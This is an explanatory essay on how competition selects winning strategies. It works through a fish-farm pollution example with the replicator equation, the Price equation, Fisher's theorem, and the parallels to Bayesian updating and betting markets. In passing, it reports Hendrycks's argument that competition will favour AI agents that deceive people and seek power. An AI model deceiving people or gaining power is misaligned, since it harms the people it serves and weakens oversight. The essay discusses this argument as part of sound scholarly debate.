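# How competition selects winning strategies, and whether it leads to harm

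## The claim and the ideas it rests on

When firms, armies, political campaigns or AI systems compete, successful strategies tend to spread, even if nobody plans it. A shop that finds a cheaper supplier grows, and its rivals find one too or close. Biologists call this pattern natural selection, and economists, philosophers and AI researchers have borrowed the idea to explain why entire industries or countries behave alike. Some of them also conclude that unchecked competition leads the whole system to do harm.

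That conclusion joins three separate links:

- Selection: competition changes which strategies are common across a whole system of competitors.
- Learning: this change amounts to the system learning something.
- Harm: what the system learns is harmful.

Each link can hold or fail without the others. For example, competitors can come and go without competition selecting any strategy. The economist Armen Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. There is nothing about these survivors to imitate, because every player tosses coins in the same way.

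Selection can also happen where it is doubtful that anything has learned. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, with petrol stations on only one road. Soon only the cars on that road are still moving. If the petrol moves to a different road, the traffic moves too, because drivers stranded there can start again, though no driver has changed course. No individual has learned anything, but one could say that the road system has learned where the petrol is, or that it has merely sorted the lucky drivers from the unlucky.

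The strategy that spreads through competition may be harmless, such as a cheaper way to bake bread. Harm can also occur without competition, since a single owner can pollute a lake as badly as a thousand rivals can. Damage alone therefore doesn't show that competition selected the strategy that caused it.

Writers often fail to separate the links. In *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, the entrepreneur Kristian Ronn describes evolution as a "universal optimization algorithm" that applies to companies and countries as well as to mice, and lists corporate fraud, fake news and overfishing among its products. One reader objected that evolution is not an optimisation algorithm. Another replied that, according to the book the first reader cited, selection is to some degree an optimising process. Their disagreement affects only the learning link, since the Grand Banks cod fishery, one of Ronn's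 examples, collapsed whether or not evolution is an optimisation algorithm.

The claim rests on old ideas. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population outgrows the food supply unless something checks it. Charles Darwin based his theory of natural selection, published in *On the Origin of Species* (1859), on Malthus's idea of a struggle for existence. Economists later applied selection to markets. Alchian (1950) described the market as a mechanism that picks survivors, crediting both Darwin and the economist Alfred Marshall in a footnote. In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that competition would drive out firms that failed to maximise profit. Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), an entry in a standard dictionary of economics, opens with Alchian's description of how markets select survivors. In 2014 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander named the harmful version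 "Moloch" in his essay "Meditations on Moloch", after a god of child sacrifice in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. He used the name for competition that makes everyone sacrifice what they value to keep up, and feared that in the long run it could destroy all human values. The argument soon entered the debate about AI. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition among corporations and militaries will favour AI agents that deceive people and gain power.

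### Selection and fitness

A strategy is any way of competing, such as a price, a battle tactic or a style of advertisement. Selection is a change in how common strategies are, caused by some doing better than others at surviving, growing or attracting imitators. It requires that competitors differ, that the differences affect how well they do, and that whatever worked carries over into the next round. A strategy's fitness is how fast it spreads relative to its rivals. A winning strategy is one whose share of the population is rising.

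Fitness is relative to whoever else is competing, so a strategy can win even if it is mediocre at what the competition rewards. Alchian likened the market to a race in which the fastest runner wins the prize even if all the runners loaf. A firm needs only a positive profit, not the largest one possible, and it makes one by doing better than its actual competitors.

The word "fittest" also carries no praise, although it sounds as if it should. Thomas Henry Huxley, a prominent public defender of Darwin's theory, warned that "fittest" suggests "best", and that "about 'best' there hangs a moral flavour". He blamed this ambiguity for the mistaken belief that people should look to the struggle for existence to improve them morally. In an 1890 letter, reproduced in Clark University's *Jungle versus Garden*, he complained that the phrase "survival of the fittest" had done much harm, because natural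 selection "may work towards degradation". His example was the epizoa, parasites that live on the outside of other animals and are very fit in Darwin's sense.

### A thousand farms on one lake

Alexander's best-known illustration is a lake of fish farms. He devised it for *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, which he wrote about five years before reposting it in 2017, and used it again in "Meditations on Moloch". A thousand identical farms, each with a different owner, share one lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each produces waste that lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month. If all the farms pollute, none of them makes any money. A filter removes all of a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run.

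If *k* farms have no filter, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars, and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k* dollars.

| Farms without a filter | A farm with a filter earns | A farm without one earns | All farms together earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 700 | $0 | $300 | $210,000 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

Suppose every farm runs a filter and one farmer, whom Alexander calls Steve, switches his off. Steve saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999 instead of $700. Switching off gains a farmer the same $299 however many farms are already polluting. But once more than 300 farms have switched off their filters, even the polluters earn less than the $700 they started with.

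Steve's waste does $1,000 of damage a month, and his neighbours bear $999 of it. Economists use the term externality for a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party who causes it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) traces the problem to prices that do not fully capture costs. In Alexander's comic example, a man sells his house to a careless wasp farmer, and both are happy with the sale, but the neighbours get stung.

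The lake is a large version of the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, the police question two prisoners separately, and each can confess or stay silent. Whatever the other does, a prisoner gets a shorter sentence by confessing. So both confess, and each ends up worse off than if both had stayed silent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes. People often read the puzzle as a conflict between individual and group rationality. The lake's payoffs follow the same order, from best to worst: a farm earns $999 if it alone pollutes, $700 if every farm filters, and $0 if none does, and it loses $299 if it alone filters while the other 999 pollute.

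That last figure explains why the farms stay stuck. The AI Alignment Forum's entry *Moloch*, edited by Ruby and Ravid, describes the condition as a bad Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no participant can do better by changing strategy alone. A farmer on the ruined lake who installs a filter alone goes from earning nothing to losing $299 a month, and the water is hardly cleaner.

Competition is negative-sum when it leaves all the participants worse off than an available alternative would. The lake is negative-sum for the farms because their combined earnings fall by $700 each time one of them turns off its filter. In a zero-sum contest, such as a poker game, one player's gain equals the others' loss, while in a positive-sum exchange, such as an ordinary purchase, all the parties can come out ahead. Whether a contest is negative-sum depends on what is counted. Ruby and Ravid give the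 example of scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications to keep up with one another. The contest is zero-sum if only grant money is counted, because the total stays the same, but every scientist is worse off once the lost hours are included.

### Whose loss counts as harm

Harm can mean a loss to the competitors themselves, to third parties, or to everyone, and an argument about harm is hard to assess unless it is clear which is meant. On Alexander's lake, the farmers themselves lose. But suppose a river carried the waste away to a town downstream. A farm without a filter would earn $1,000 whatever its neighbours did, and a farm with one would earn $700, so dropping the filters would make every farmer richer. There would be no prisoner's dilemma among the farmers, and the townspeople would suffer all the harm.

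Competition that hurts the competitors can benefit other people. Suppose the thousand farms agree to keep the price of fish high. Each farm does better by undercutting the others a little, so the agreement collapses and profits fall. As with the filters, each farmer pursues their own advantage and all end up poorer, but people who buy fish pay less. This is why governments prosecute price-fixing. Similarly, in the original prisoner's dilemma, the public may be glad that both prisoners confessed.

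Ronn grants that self-interest in free markets has created vast wealth and lifted billions of people out of poverty. The harms he lists fall on very different victims. A parasite weakens its host and may itself do well, while a cancer kills the body it lives in and so dies too. Tax competition between small countries can leave public services short of money while enriching the companies that move. These cases do not support one another as evidence about harm until someone specifies who loses, and compared with what. Participants have a reason to want a competition changed if it injures them, but they lack that reason if only bystanders suffer.

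### Selection and incentives

Steve's neighbours might give up their filters because of incentives, if they work out that a filter does not pay and switch it off. Selection could also remove the filters without anyone thinking about it, because farms that run them gradually go out of business or fewer people imitate those farms. Both processes leave the lake in the same state.

Alchian's paper is largely about how far selection can go by itself. He argued that those who make positive profits survive and those who make losses disappear, whatever their reasoning or motives. The survivors may look as though they had adapted to their environment when the environment has "adopted" them. When wages rise, for example, an economist who believes in incentives expects managers to notice the higher cost and replace some workers with machines. Alchian supposed that every businessman, when asked, says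 he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happened to employ fewer workers per unit of capital would still have lower costs and a better chance of survival, so the average firm would end up with fewer workers anyway. A survey of managers could not refute the economist's prediction, because the prediction doesn't depend on what managers think.

He did not believe that real businesses behave this blindly. He wrote that under uncertainty, firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, from their usual mark-ups to their "proper" advertising policy. Copying mixes the two processes. The copier's motive is to succeed, but the copier need not understand why the method works. Copying still counts as selection because the strategy spreads as a result of having already done better somewhere.

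The prisoner's dilemma can also be described in terms of either reasoning or selection. In the usual version, two prisoners each reason that they should confess. In evolutionary versions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, members of a population play the game repeatedly and those with higher payoffs "reproduce" faster, so no one needs to reason. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950 and asked two people to play it a hundred times. One of them was Alchian, and he and his opponent often cooperated.

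In Alexander's lake example, the filters at first disappear through copying. The other farmers notice that Steve earns more and disconnect their filters too, and no farm goes bankrupt. This fits the arithmetic, because a farm with a filter stays in profit until 700 others have switched theirs off. By Alchian's test, the market would not eliminate any conscientious farmer before then. Past that point, the remaining filter owners run at a loss, and those who still refuse to switch off their filters close. Incentives alone could also remove the filters. If all thousand farmers saw the payoff table and switched off their filters on the same morning, selection would have played no part, because no farm would ever have earned more than another.

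The difference between incentives and selection matters most when someone proposes better motives as the cure. Alexander's FAQ holds that a self-interested person never has any incentive to use a filter. A reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, objects that his pessimism assumes complete selfishness and that people who are only 95% selfish might fare much better. This is a good objection to an argument from incentives. A farmer who cares about the neighbours may well give up $299 a month, and she can afford to while fewer than 700 farms are polluting. The objection is weaker against an argument from selection, because a farm that runs at a loss closes however kind its owner is. Hendrycks relies on selection when he argues that even if some developers build altruistic AI systems, less altruistic systems from other developers will outcompete them. Good intentions at one company do not answer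 that argument, but evidence that altruistic systems can survive in the market would.

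## How competition changes the mix of strategies

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out the three requirements for selection: variation, differences in success, and inheritance. He stated them in terms general enough to apply to businesses, such as fish farms, as well as to organisms.

Selection can only change the shares of strategies that somebody already uses, so variation has to come first. In Alexander's *Non-Libertarian FAQ*, all thousand farms on the lake run filters, and nobody has a richer polluter to copy until Steve gets tired of paying for his filter and switches it off. The farmers later sign a pact to switch their filters back on, but one holdout, Mike, is enough to restart the decline.

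The variants also have to differ in success, because a variant spreads only if it does better than the others. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a "Frodo gene" that saves its whole species from extinction. The gene becomes no more common within the species, because carriers and non-carriers benefit equally. Similarly, Steve's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so it doesn't reduce his lead over his neighbours or slow the spread of his strategy.

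Finally, the trait that led to success has to be passed on. Yudkowsky points out that a long-burning star is more likely to be visible tonight, but new stars do not copy its longevity, so improvements do not accumulate. The success itself does not have to be inherited. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, faults Lewontin's 1970 wording for requiring fitness itself to be heritable. If tall people have more children in one generation, the next generation will be taller even if height then stops affecting how many children people have. Height has then evolved although fitness was not inherited.

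### Four channels of spread

On the lake, a strategy can gain ground in four ways.

| Channel | On the lake | Speed | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure and exit | Farms with filters go bankrupt | Slow, since a firm can live on savings or thin profits | Survivors keep their own strategy, but newcomers may not adopt it |
| Growth of winners | Polluters buy out their neighbours | Limited by profits and credit | High while the same people are in charge |
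| Imitation | Neighbours see what Steve earns and disconnect their filters | As fast as news of his success travels | High for a visible habit, low for a hidden one |
| Deliberate adoption | Farmers work out the payoffs for themselves | Immediate, if they all do the sum at once | No original to copy, so it depends on their reasoning |

Of the channels, exit most resembles natural selection, but it explains little about what companies are like. Yudkowsky argues that people design a firm's complex features, and that whether the firm later goes bankrupt explains only a little more of what an observer sees. Growth preserves more detail, because an expanding firm can bring its existing staff and routines into its new operations. But spin-off companies resemble their parents only loosely. Much of a company's character comes from its senior officers, and Yudkowsky notes that chief executives cannot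 be duplicated for a new company.

Imitation can change the mix of strategies without any births or deaths. One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that rivals can copy a firm's successful idea. Another answered that very few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, although W. Edwards Deming and others had promoted it since the 1930s. A farmer can see that a filter is switched off, but it is much harder to tell which of a factory's many practices makes its products reliable.

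People are also less consistent imitators than the simplest models assume. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) analysed a prisoner's dilemma played by 400 people in groups of 16. Each person played four neighbours at a time for 25 rounds, and after each round saw what those neighbours had done and earned. About three-quarters of players' moves matched the previous move of their best-paid neighbour, but shuffling the neighbourhoods in the data, which ruled out real copying, weakened the match only slightly. Defecting nearly always paid best, so anyone who defected for any reason looked like an imitator. Players switched more often when the other strategy was further ahead in earnings. They also sometimes switched when all four neighbours were doing the same as they were, which keeps adding variation.

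People can deliberately choose to pollute without having seen another polluter succeed. In practice, though, deliberate adoption overlaps with imitation, because the evidence that convinces people is often somebody else's success.

### The replicator equation on the lake

The simplest mathematical model of selection is the replicator equation:

next share = present share × (strategy's payoff ÷ average payoff)

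A strategy's share of the population in the next round is *p*′ = *p* × *f* ÷ *F*, where *p* is its share now, *f* is what a competitor using it earns, and *F* is the average earned by all competitors. A strategy that earns the average keeps its share, and one that earns 10% more than the average has its share multiplied by 1.1. Population geneticists had the formula first, and economists and game theorists later gave it its present name (*Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, 2012).

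Let *p* be the share of the lake's farms that have no filter. A farm without a filter earns 1,000 − 1,000*p* dollars a month, and a farm with one earns 700 − 1,000*p*. The average across all farms is 700 − 700*p*. The polluters' payoff divided by the average is therefore 1,000(1 − *p*) / [700(1 − *p*)] = 10/7, so their share grows by about 43% in every round, however dirty the water is.

Suppose ten of the thousand farms start without filters.

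| Round | Share without filters | A farm without one earns | A farm with one earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | $990 | $690 | $693 |
| 2 | 2.0% | $980 | $680 | $686 |
| 4 | 4.2% | $958 | $658 | $671 |
| 6 | 8.5% | $915 | $615 | $641 |
| 8 | 17.3% | $827 | $527 | $579 |
| 10 | 35.4% | $646 | $346 | $452 |
| 11 | 50.6% | $494 | $194 | $346 |
| 12 | 72.2% | $278 | −$22 | $194 |

Polluters become the majority in the eleventh round, by which time the average profit has halved. They still earn $300 more than filter owners, as in every earlier round, but they now earn less than filter owners did at the start. A farmer might hardly notice the trend at first, since the average falls by only $52 over the first six rounds, but it falls by $106 in the eleventh round alone.

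After round 12 the equation stops working, because it would give the polluters 103% of the lake. The formula treats payoffs as rates of growth, which can't sensibly fall below zero when a farm loses money. In reality the remaining filter owners would switch or close. A "round" lasts however long the farms take to respond fully to the latest profits, which might be a month if they copy one another and decades if they wait for bankruptcies.

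### The Price equation

The replicator equation follows one strategy's share. George Price, a former Manhattan Project chemist who took up evolutionary theory in London, found a more general formula for the average of any trait that can be measured:

change in average trait = covariance of fitness and trait + average change in transmission

In symbols, Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*), where:

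- *z* is one competitor's value for the trait. For the lake, let it be 1 for a farm without a filter and 0 for a farm with one.
- *Z* is the average of *z* across all competitors, here the share of polluters, and Δ*Z* is how much it changes in a round.
- *w* is a competitor's relative fitness, meaning its payoff divided by the average payoff.
- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance, which is positive when competitors with more of the trait tend to be fitter. To calculate it, multiply *w* by *z* for each competitor, average the results, and subtract the average *w* times the average *z*.
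- Δ*z* is the difference between a competitor and its successors in the next round, whether they are its offspring, its own later self or its imitators.
- E means the average over all competitors.

At the start, a polluting farm has a relative fitness of 990 ÷ 693, or about 1.43. Polluters are 1% of the farms, so the average of *w* × *z* is 0.0143. Subtracting 1 × 0.01 leaves a covariance of 0.0043. If every successor keeps its predecessor's strategy, Δ*z* is zero, and the polluters' share rises by 0.43 percentage points to 1.43%. The replicator equation gives the same answer.

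The second term, transmission, matters when successors differ from their predecessors. If all the farmers switch off their filters at the same time, no farm has outgrown another or been copied by another, so the covariance is zero and the whole change falls under transmission. If Steve's neighbours copy him because he is richer, they count as his successors, and the change falls under selection. How the change is split between the two terms therefore depends on who counts as whose successor.

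Deliberate design can make the transmission term very large. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI programs that write their own successors, and a successor may have little in common with the program that wrote it. In the most extreme case, each program writes exactly one successor. Selection then has no effect, because every program leaves the same number of successors, and fitness can fall towards zero if each successor is worse than the last.

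Price's equation is an identity, true by definition for any two populations once someone has matched successors to predecessors, so it cannot predict any of this by itself. Some critics have compared it to the footballer's joke that a team will win the next match by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that this is what a child learning the game needs to know. The equation defines selection in a way that applies equally to genes and fish farms, but predicting how much selection will occur requires a model of who earns what.

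### Fisher's theorem and the falling average

Selection does not always make a population fitter on average, and the lake is a counterexample. In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which many readers wrongly took to mean that selection always raises average fitness.

Harris shows that if copying is perfect and each strategy's fitness is fixed, average fitness rises each round by the variance of fitness divided by average fitness. This follows from the Price equation when the trait is fitness itself. Variance measures how widely values are spread and is never negative, so average fitness cannot fall. As *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) notes, the rise ends once the fittest type has taken over and no variance is left.

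That guarantee does hold for the river version of the farms, where the waste harms only the town downstream and profits stay fixed at $1,000 for a polluting farm and $700 for a clean one. If polluters start at 1% of the farms, they pass half in the thirteenth round. By then the farms' average profit has risen from $703 to $853, and it keeps rising toward $1,000 as the town receives more waste.

The lake differs because its payoffs are frequency-dependent, meaning that what a strategy earns depends on how common it and its rivals are. Biologists often picture selection as a climb up a fixed landscape whose height represents fitness. Under frequency dependence, as *Density games* puts it, the landscape changes as the population moves over it. On the lake it sinks, so both strategies earn less as the winning one spreads. The gap between them stays at $300, so frequency dependence doesn't affect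 which one wins.

Fisher's theorem still describes part of the change in average fitness. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, explains that Fisher meant only the part caused directly by selection. Fisher classed other effects as "deterioration of the environment", which could include the behaviour of an individual's neighbours. Biologists at first took the theorem to describe the whole change, then dismissed it when simple models showed average fitness falling. Price later showed that Fisher's narrower statement was correct, though he was disappointed that it "does not say more".

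In the first round on the lake, the variance of profits is 891, and dividing it by the average profit of $693 gives a gain from selection of $1.29 a farm. But the polluters' share also rises by 0.43 percentage points, and the extra waste costs every farm $4.29. The average profit therefore falls by $3, from $693 to $690.

Kokko (2021) makes the same division in *The stagnation paradox* by asking how a new type does in the old environment and then in the one it creates. When Steve pollutes a clean lake, he earns $299 more than before. Once everybody has followed him, he earns $999 less than he did as the only polluter, which leaves him $700 worse off than before anyone polluted.

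In real populations, winning a contest is poor evidence of how well the winner will do once its rivals have gone. A laboratory experiment has followed *E. coli* bacteria for more than 70,000 generations, and the evolved bacteria generally outnumber their ancestors when the two compete in one flask. Kokko reports that when the two are grown separately, the evolved populations yield fewer cells than their ancestors. This is not clearly a decline, because the evolved cells are also larger.

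Average success can also stay the same. Kokko imagines two strains of a million individuals each in a space that holds only two million. The fitter strain leaves 1.7 descendants for each one its rival leaves, so it grows to about 1.26 million while its rival shrinks to 0.74 million. Once the rival is extinct, each member of the winning strain leaves one descendant on average, and the total is still two million.

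Selection can still raise average fitness when a strategy's fitness depends on how common it is. *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems* (2017) discusses a simple model of this in which selection climbs towards peaks of average fitness. This kind of model requires both parties to an encounter to receive the same payoff. For example, when drivers choose a side of the road, whatever helps one driver avoid a crash helps the other too, so crashes become rarer as the more common convention spreads. A rise in average fitness is guaranteed when payoffs are fixed and copying is faithful. Otherwise, it depends on whether winners take from others or share with them. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, concludes that variance in fitness brings change, but not necessarily progress.

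### What stops or blurs selection

Perry Metzger predicted that selection pressure will exist wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky objects in his post that this leaves out how much selection pressure there will be. *The Selfish Machine*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar objection to Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour selfish AI systems. Lewontin's conditions are only the minimum for natural selection, and processes that meet them range from textbook examples to very marginal cases.

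Selection requires heritable variation, which people can sometimes remove on purpose. Yudkowsky discusses a proposal by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt the instructions inside self-copying machines so that changing a single bit would scramble the whole set. A miscopied machine would then be useless, rather than slightly different and perhaps slightly better at spreading.

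Luck can hide even a large advantage. Suppose storms and disease make each farm's monthly profit vary at random, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1,000. Steve will then earn less than the average filter owner in nearly two months out of five, despite his $300 advantage. Neighbours who compare a full year's accounts will still be misled about 15% of the time. The replicator equation leaves out such accidents because it describes an infinite population, as *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas* explains. In a finite population, a good strategy can vanish while it is still rare. Yudkowsky gives the standard estimate for genes, which is that a mutation with a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading to the whole population.

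Copying errors work against selection even when everyone can see which strategy is ahead. Suppose that each round, 30% of the farms that would have polluted get a filter instead, because the local contractor fits one by default. Selection multiplies the polluters' share by 10/7 and the errors multiply it by 7/10, so the share stays at 1%. Frank (2012) describes this kind of balance in general terms, where the gains from selection equal the decay in transmission.

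Copying errors can also change which strategy wins. A method that earns $1,000 but fails completely in half of all copies spreads more slowly than one that earns $700 and always copies well. Harris describes the biological version, "survival of the flattest", in which a moderately fit type that tolerates mutations beats a fitter one whose mutated offspring do badly. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect.

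Slow turnover delays changes in the mix of strategies. If only a tenth of the farms respond to profits in each round, polluters take 94 rounds instead of 11 to make up more than half of the farms. Yudkowsky estimates that a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and that corporations would have gone through at most ten generations so far, even if they copied themselves as exactly as DNA does. Imitation removes the need to wait for new generations for any practice that an existing firm can adopt, but not for the kind of deep structure that only a new firm could have.

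The longer a strategy takes to spread, the more likely conditions are to change first. In the river version, cutting the polluters' advantage from 43% to 3% would lengthen the time they need to become a majority from 13 rounds to 156. If a round lasts a year, the law, the technology and the price of fish will have changed many times by then, and the polluters may have lost their advantage. Rivals are part of these conditions, and they change too. *Host–parasite coevolution* quotes Fisher, who thought that changes in climate probably mattered less than the "evolutionary changes in progress in associated organisms".

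These limits are most severe for complicated strategies. Yudkowsky argued that competition among firms could not build intricate machinery the way evolution built the eye, which takes many generations of small improvements, faithfully copied. One reader replied that selection can do serious damage without building anything. If self-copying machines have a circuit that stops them from copying, a single mutant with a broken circuit could multiply without limit. Switching off a filter is just as simple, so the harm to the lake requires very little of the faithful copying over many generations that Yudkowsky showed to be scarce among firms.

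## Whether selection across a system is a form of learning

On the lake, the share of farms without filters climbed from 1% to 72% in twelve rounds, much as a person's confidence in an idea might grow as evidence came in. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, because the replicator equation has the form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

new probability = old probability × (likelihood ÷ average likelihood)

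The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Suppose one coin in a hundred has two heads and the rest are fair. Someone who draws a coin at random should be 1% confident that it has two heads. That confidence should rise to 2% after one toss lands heads, and to 56% after seven heads in a row. A strategy's market share grows in the same way if it starts at 1% and the strategy leaves twice as many successors as its rival in every round. The share reaches 2% after one round and 56% after seven.

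| Bayes' rule | Replicator equation | First round on the lake |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of a hypothesis | Present share of a strategy | 1% of farms have no filter |
| Likelihood of the evidence | Fitness of the strategy | $990 |
| Average likelihood | Average fitness | $693 |
| Revised probability | Next share | 1.43% |

Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently noticed the match between selection and Bayesian updating. Both treat Bayesian updating as the simpler process, because a strategy's fitness can depend on how common it is, whereas the likelihood of a coin landing heads does not depend on who believes what. On the lake, polluters earn 1.43 times as much as filter owners at the start and 1.87 times as much after ten rounds, so the "evidence"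 for polluting gets stronger as more farms pollute. In the river version, where profits stay at $1,000 and $700, selection is an ordinary Bayesian update repeated every round.

The match alone doesn't show that a population learns anything. Money in savings accounts with different interest rates follows the same formula, since each account's share of the total changes according to its rate, but the accounts don't learn. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) makes this objection more generally, arguing that the equation describes any proportional growth in which the shares must add up to one.

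The match also fails when new variants appear. Bayes' rule redistributes probability among a fixed list of hypotheses, and a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero, but mutation adds to the list. Iacovacci credits Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, with showing that selection plus mutation is not a Bayesian update. It corresponds instead to the step in which a forecaster estimates how things may have changed before the next evidence arrives.

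Iacovacci prefers to compare evolution to a series of experiments. Each mutation is a trial in which the parent is the control and the mutant offspring gets the treatment, and selection keeps the mutations that do not reduce fitness. The comparison assumes that treating one individual does not affect the others, which is false when fitness depends on what others do. An experiment on Steve alone would show that he gains $299 a month by switching off a filter, but it would not measure the $999 that his neighbours lose.

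### The multiplicative weights algorithm

Computer scientists use a very similar rule, called the multiplicative weights algorithm, and readily call it learning. Suppose an investor follows ten advisers and divides her trust among them. After each day she multiplies her trust in each adviser by 1 + *ε* × (the payoff from that adviser's tip), then rescales the ten numbers to add up to one. The learning rate, *ε*, sets how strongly she reacts to a single day.

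Its main advantage is a guarantee about regret, the gap between what she earned and what she would have earned by following the single best adviser throughout. With a suitably small learning rate, her average regret per day shrinks towards zero, even if she never finds out why the best adviser was right.

Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2012), in *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution*, proved that sexual reproduction can follow this algorithm when selection is weak, meaning that every combination of genes has a fitness between 1 − *s* and 1 + *s* for some tiny *s*. Each gene corresponds to an investor, its variants to the advisers, their shares of the population to the weights, and *s* to the learning rate. A variant's payoff is its average fitness across all the genetic partners it meets, so selection favours variants that work well with many different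 partners. Every gene in the model receives the same payoff, so the game is one of pure coordination.

In a later version, *Algorithms, games, and evolution*, Chastain and colleagues (2014) added that the algorithm maximises a trade-off between accumulated performance and entropy, a measure of how evenly the population is spread across variants. They suggested that this might help explain why evolution preserves so much diversity. In *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, Meir and Parkes (2015) confirmed the match without assuming weak selection, but rejected the suggested advantage. They argued that a population has the supposedly maximised property at any resting point it reaches, so the property does not show that evolution has found a good one.

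Without sex, the match is simpler, because the whole population acts as a single investor. *Making the most of potential* shows algebraically that as the learning rate grows without limit, the 1 in the formula stops mattering and the rule becomes exactly the replicator equation. But the usual regret guarantee relies on a small learning rate, and *Game changing mutation* points out that at a small learning rate the algorithm does not even approximate replicator dynamics. A population that follows the replicator equation therefore needs a different guarantee, which betting markets supply.

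### A betting market as a forecaster

Ann and Ben have $50 each and bet every day on whether it will rain. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 80%, Ben thinks it is 40%, and neither ever changes their mind. Each splits all their money between the two outcomes in proportion to their beliefs, so Ann puts $40 on rain and $10 on dry weather, while Ben puts $20 on rain and $30 on dry weather. Of the $100 in the pot, $60 is on rain, so the market forecast is 60%.

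If it rains, those who backed rain share the pot in proportion to their stakes. Ann then has $66.67 and Ben has $33.33. When they bet again, $66.67 of the pot is on rain, so the market forecast rises to 67% even though nobody has changed their opinion. If it stays dry, Ann is left with $25 and the forecast falls to 50%.

Dividing money in this way is equivalent to the Kelly criterion, a betting rule that maximises the expected growth rate of a bettor's wealth. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) proved that if everyone follows this rule, the market price is the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs, and each result changes a bettor's share of the wealth exactly as Bayes' rule would change the probability that the bettor is right.

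They also simulated 100 bettors with equal money and randomly chosen, fixed beliefs. The event had a 50% chance of happening in each of 150 rounds, and the price closely followed how often it had happened. After 15 rounds, the event had happened ten times, and the richest bettors were those who believed its probability was about two-thirds. The spread of wealth across beliefs matched the curve a statistician would calculate from those 15 results.

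The market's guarantee concerns log loss, a standard penalty for forecasts. If a forecaster gave probability *p* to what actually happened, the loss for that round is ln(1/*p*). A confident and correct forecast costs almost nothing, a 50% forecast costs 0.69, and a forecast that gave 1% to the actual outcome costs 4.6. Let *L* be the market's total loss over all rounds, *Lᵢ* the total loss of one bettor, and *w* that bettor's initial share of the money. Then:

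- Multiplying the gains and losses of every round together gives the bettor a final share of *w* × e^(*L* − *Lᵢ*).
- Nobody can end up with more than all the money, so this share is at most 1.
- Taking logarithms gives *L* ≤ *Lᵢ* + ln(1/*w*).

If 100 bettors start with equal wealth, the market's total loss exceeds the best bettor's by at most ln(100), or about 4.6. This limit applies to the entire history, so over 1,000 rounds it averages less than 0.005 a round. It holds even if an opponent picks the outcomes to make the market fail.

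A weighted average can forecast better than its typical member because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Shalizi, crediting the social scientist Scott Page, notes that when forecasters are scored by squared error, the average forecast beats the average forecaster by exactly the variance of their forecasts. Selection can remove this advantage. If it rains on two days in three, the market's 67% forecast after the first rainy day is exactly right. But Ann's belief is closer to the truth than Ben's, so she will eventually hold nearly all the money, and the market will settle at her 80%. This is less of a problem in a market with many bettors, because someone's belief is likely to be close to the truth.

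Markets do not always enrich the people with the most accurate beliefs. An accurate bettor who bets everything on the more likely outcome each time will almost certainly go bankrupt. A less accurate bettor can also come out ahead by saving more. Suppose the true chance of rain is 80%, as Ann believes, and Ben now believes it is 70%. Ann's wealth grows relative to Ben's by about 2.6% a round on average. But if she spends 5% of her money each round and he spends nothing, she falls behind him at about the same rate, and the market's forecast drifts towards his 70%.

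Cautious betting has a milder effect. When Beygelzimer and colleagues had every bettor stake only a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept fluctuating, as though older results counted for less.

### Low regret on a ruined lake

The betting proof uses only the fact that a share cannot exceed 100%, so it also applies to the fish farms. As long as the replicator equation holds for the lake, the polluters' share is their initial 1% multiplied each round by the ratio of their profit to the average profit. The logarithms of those ratios therefore cannot add up to more than ln(100), or about 4.6. Over the first twelve rounds, they add up to 12 × ln(10/7), or about 4.3. By the standard that makes the betting market a good learner, the lake is also a good learner, even as the average farm's profit falls from $693 a month to $194.

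Adding up the twelve rounds shows how both can be true.

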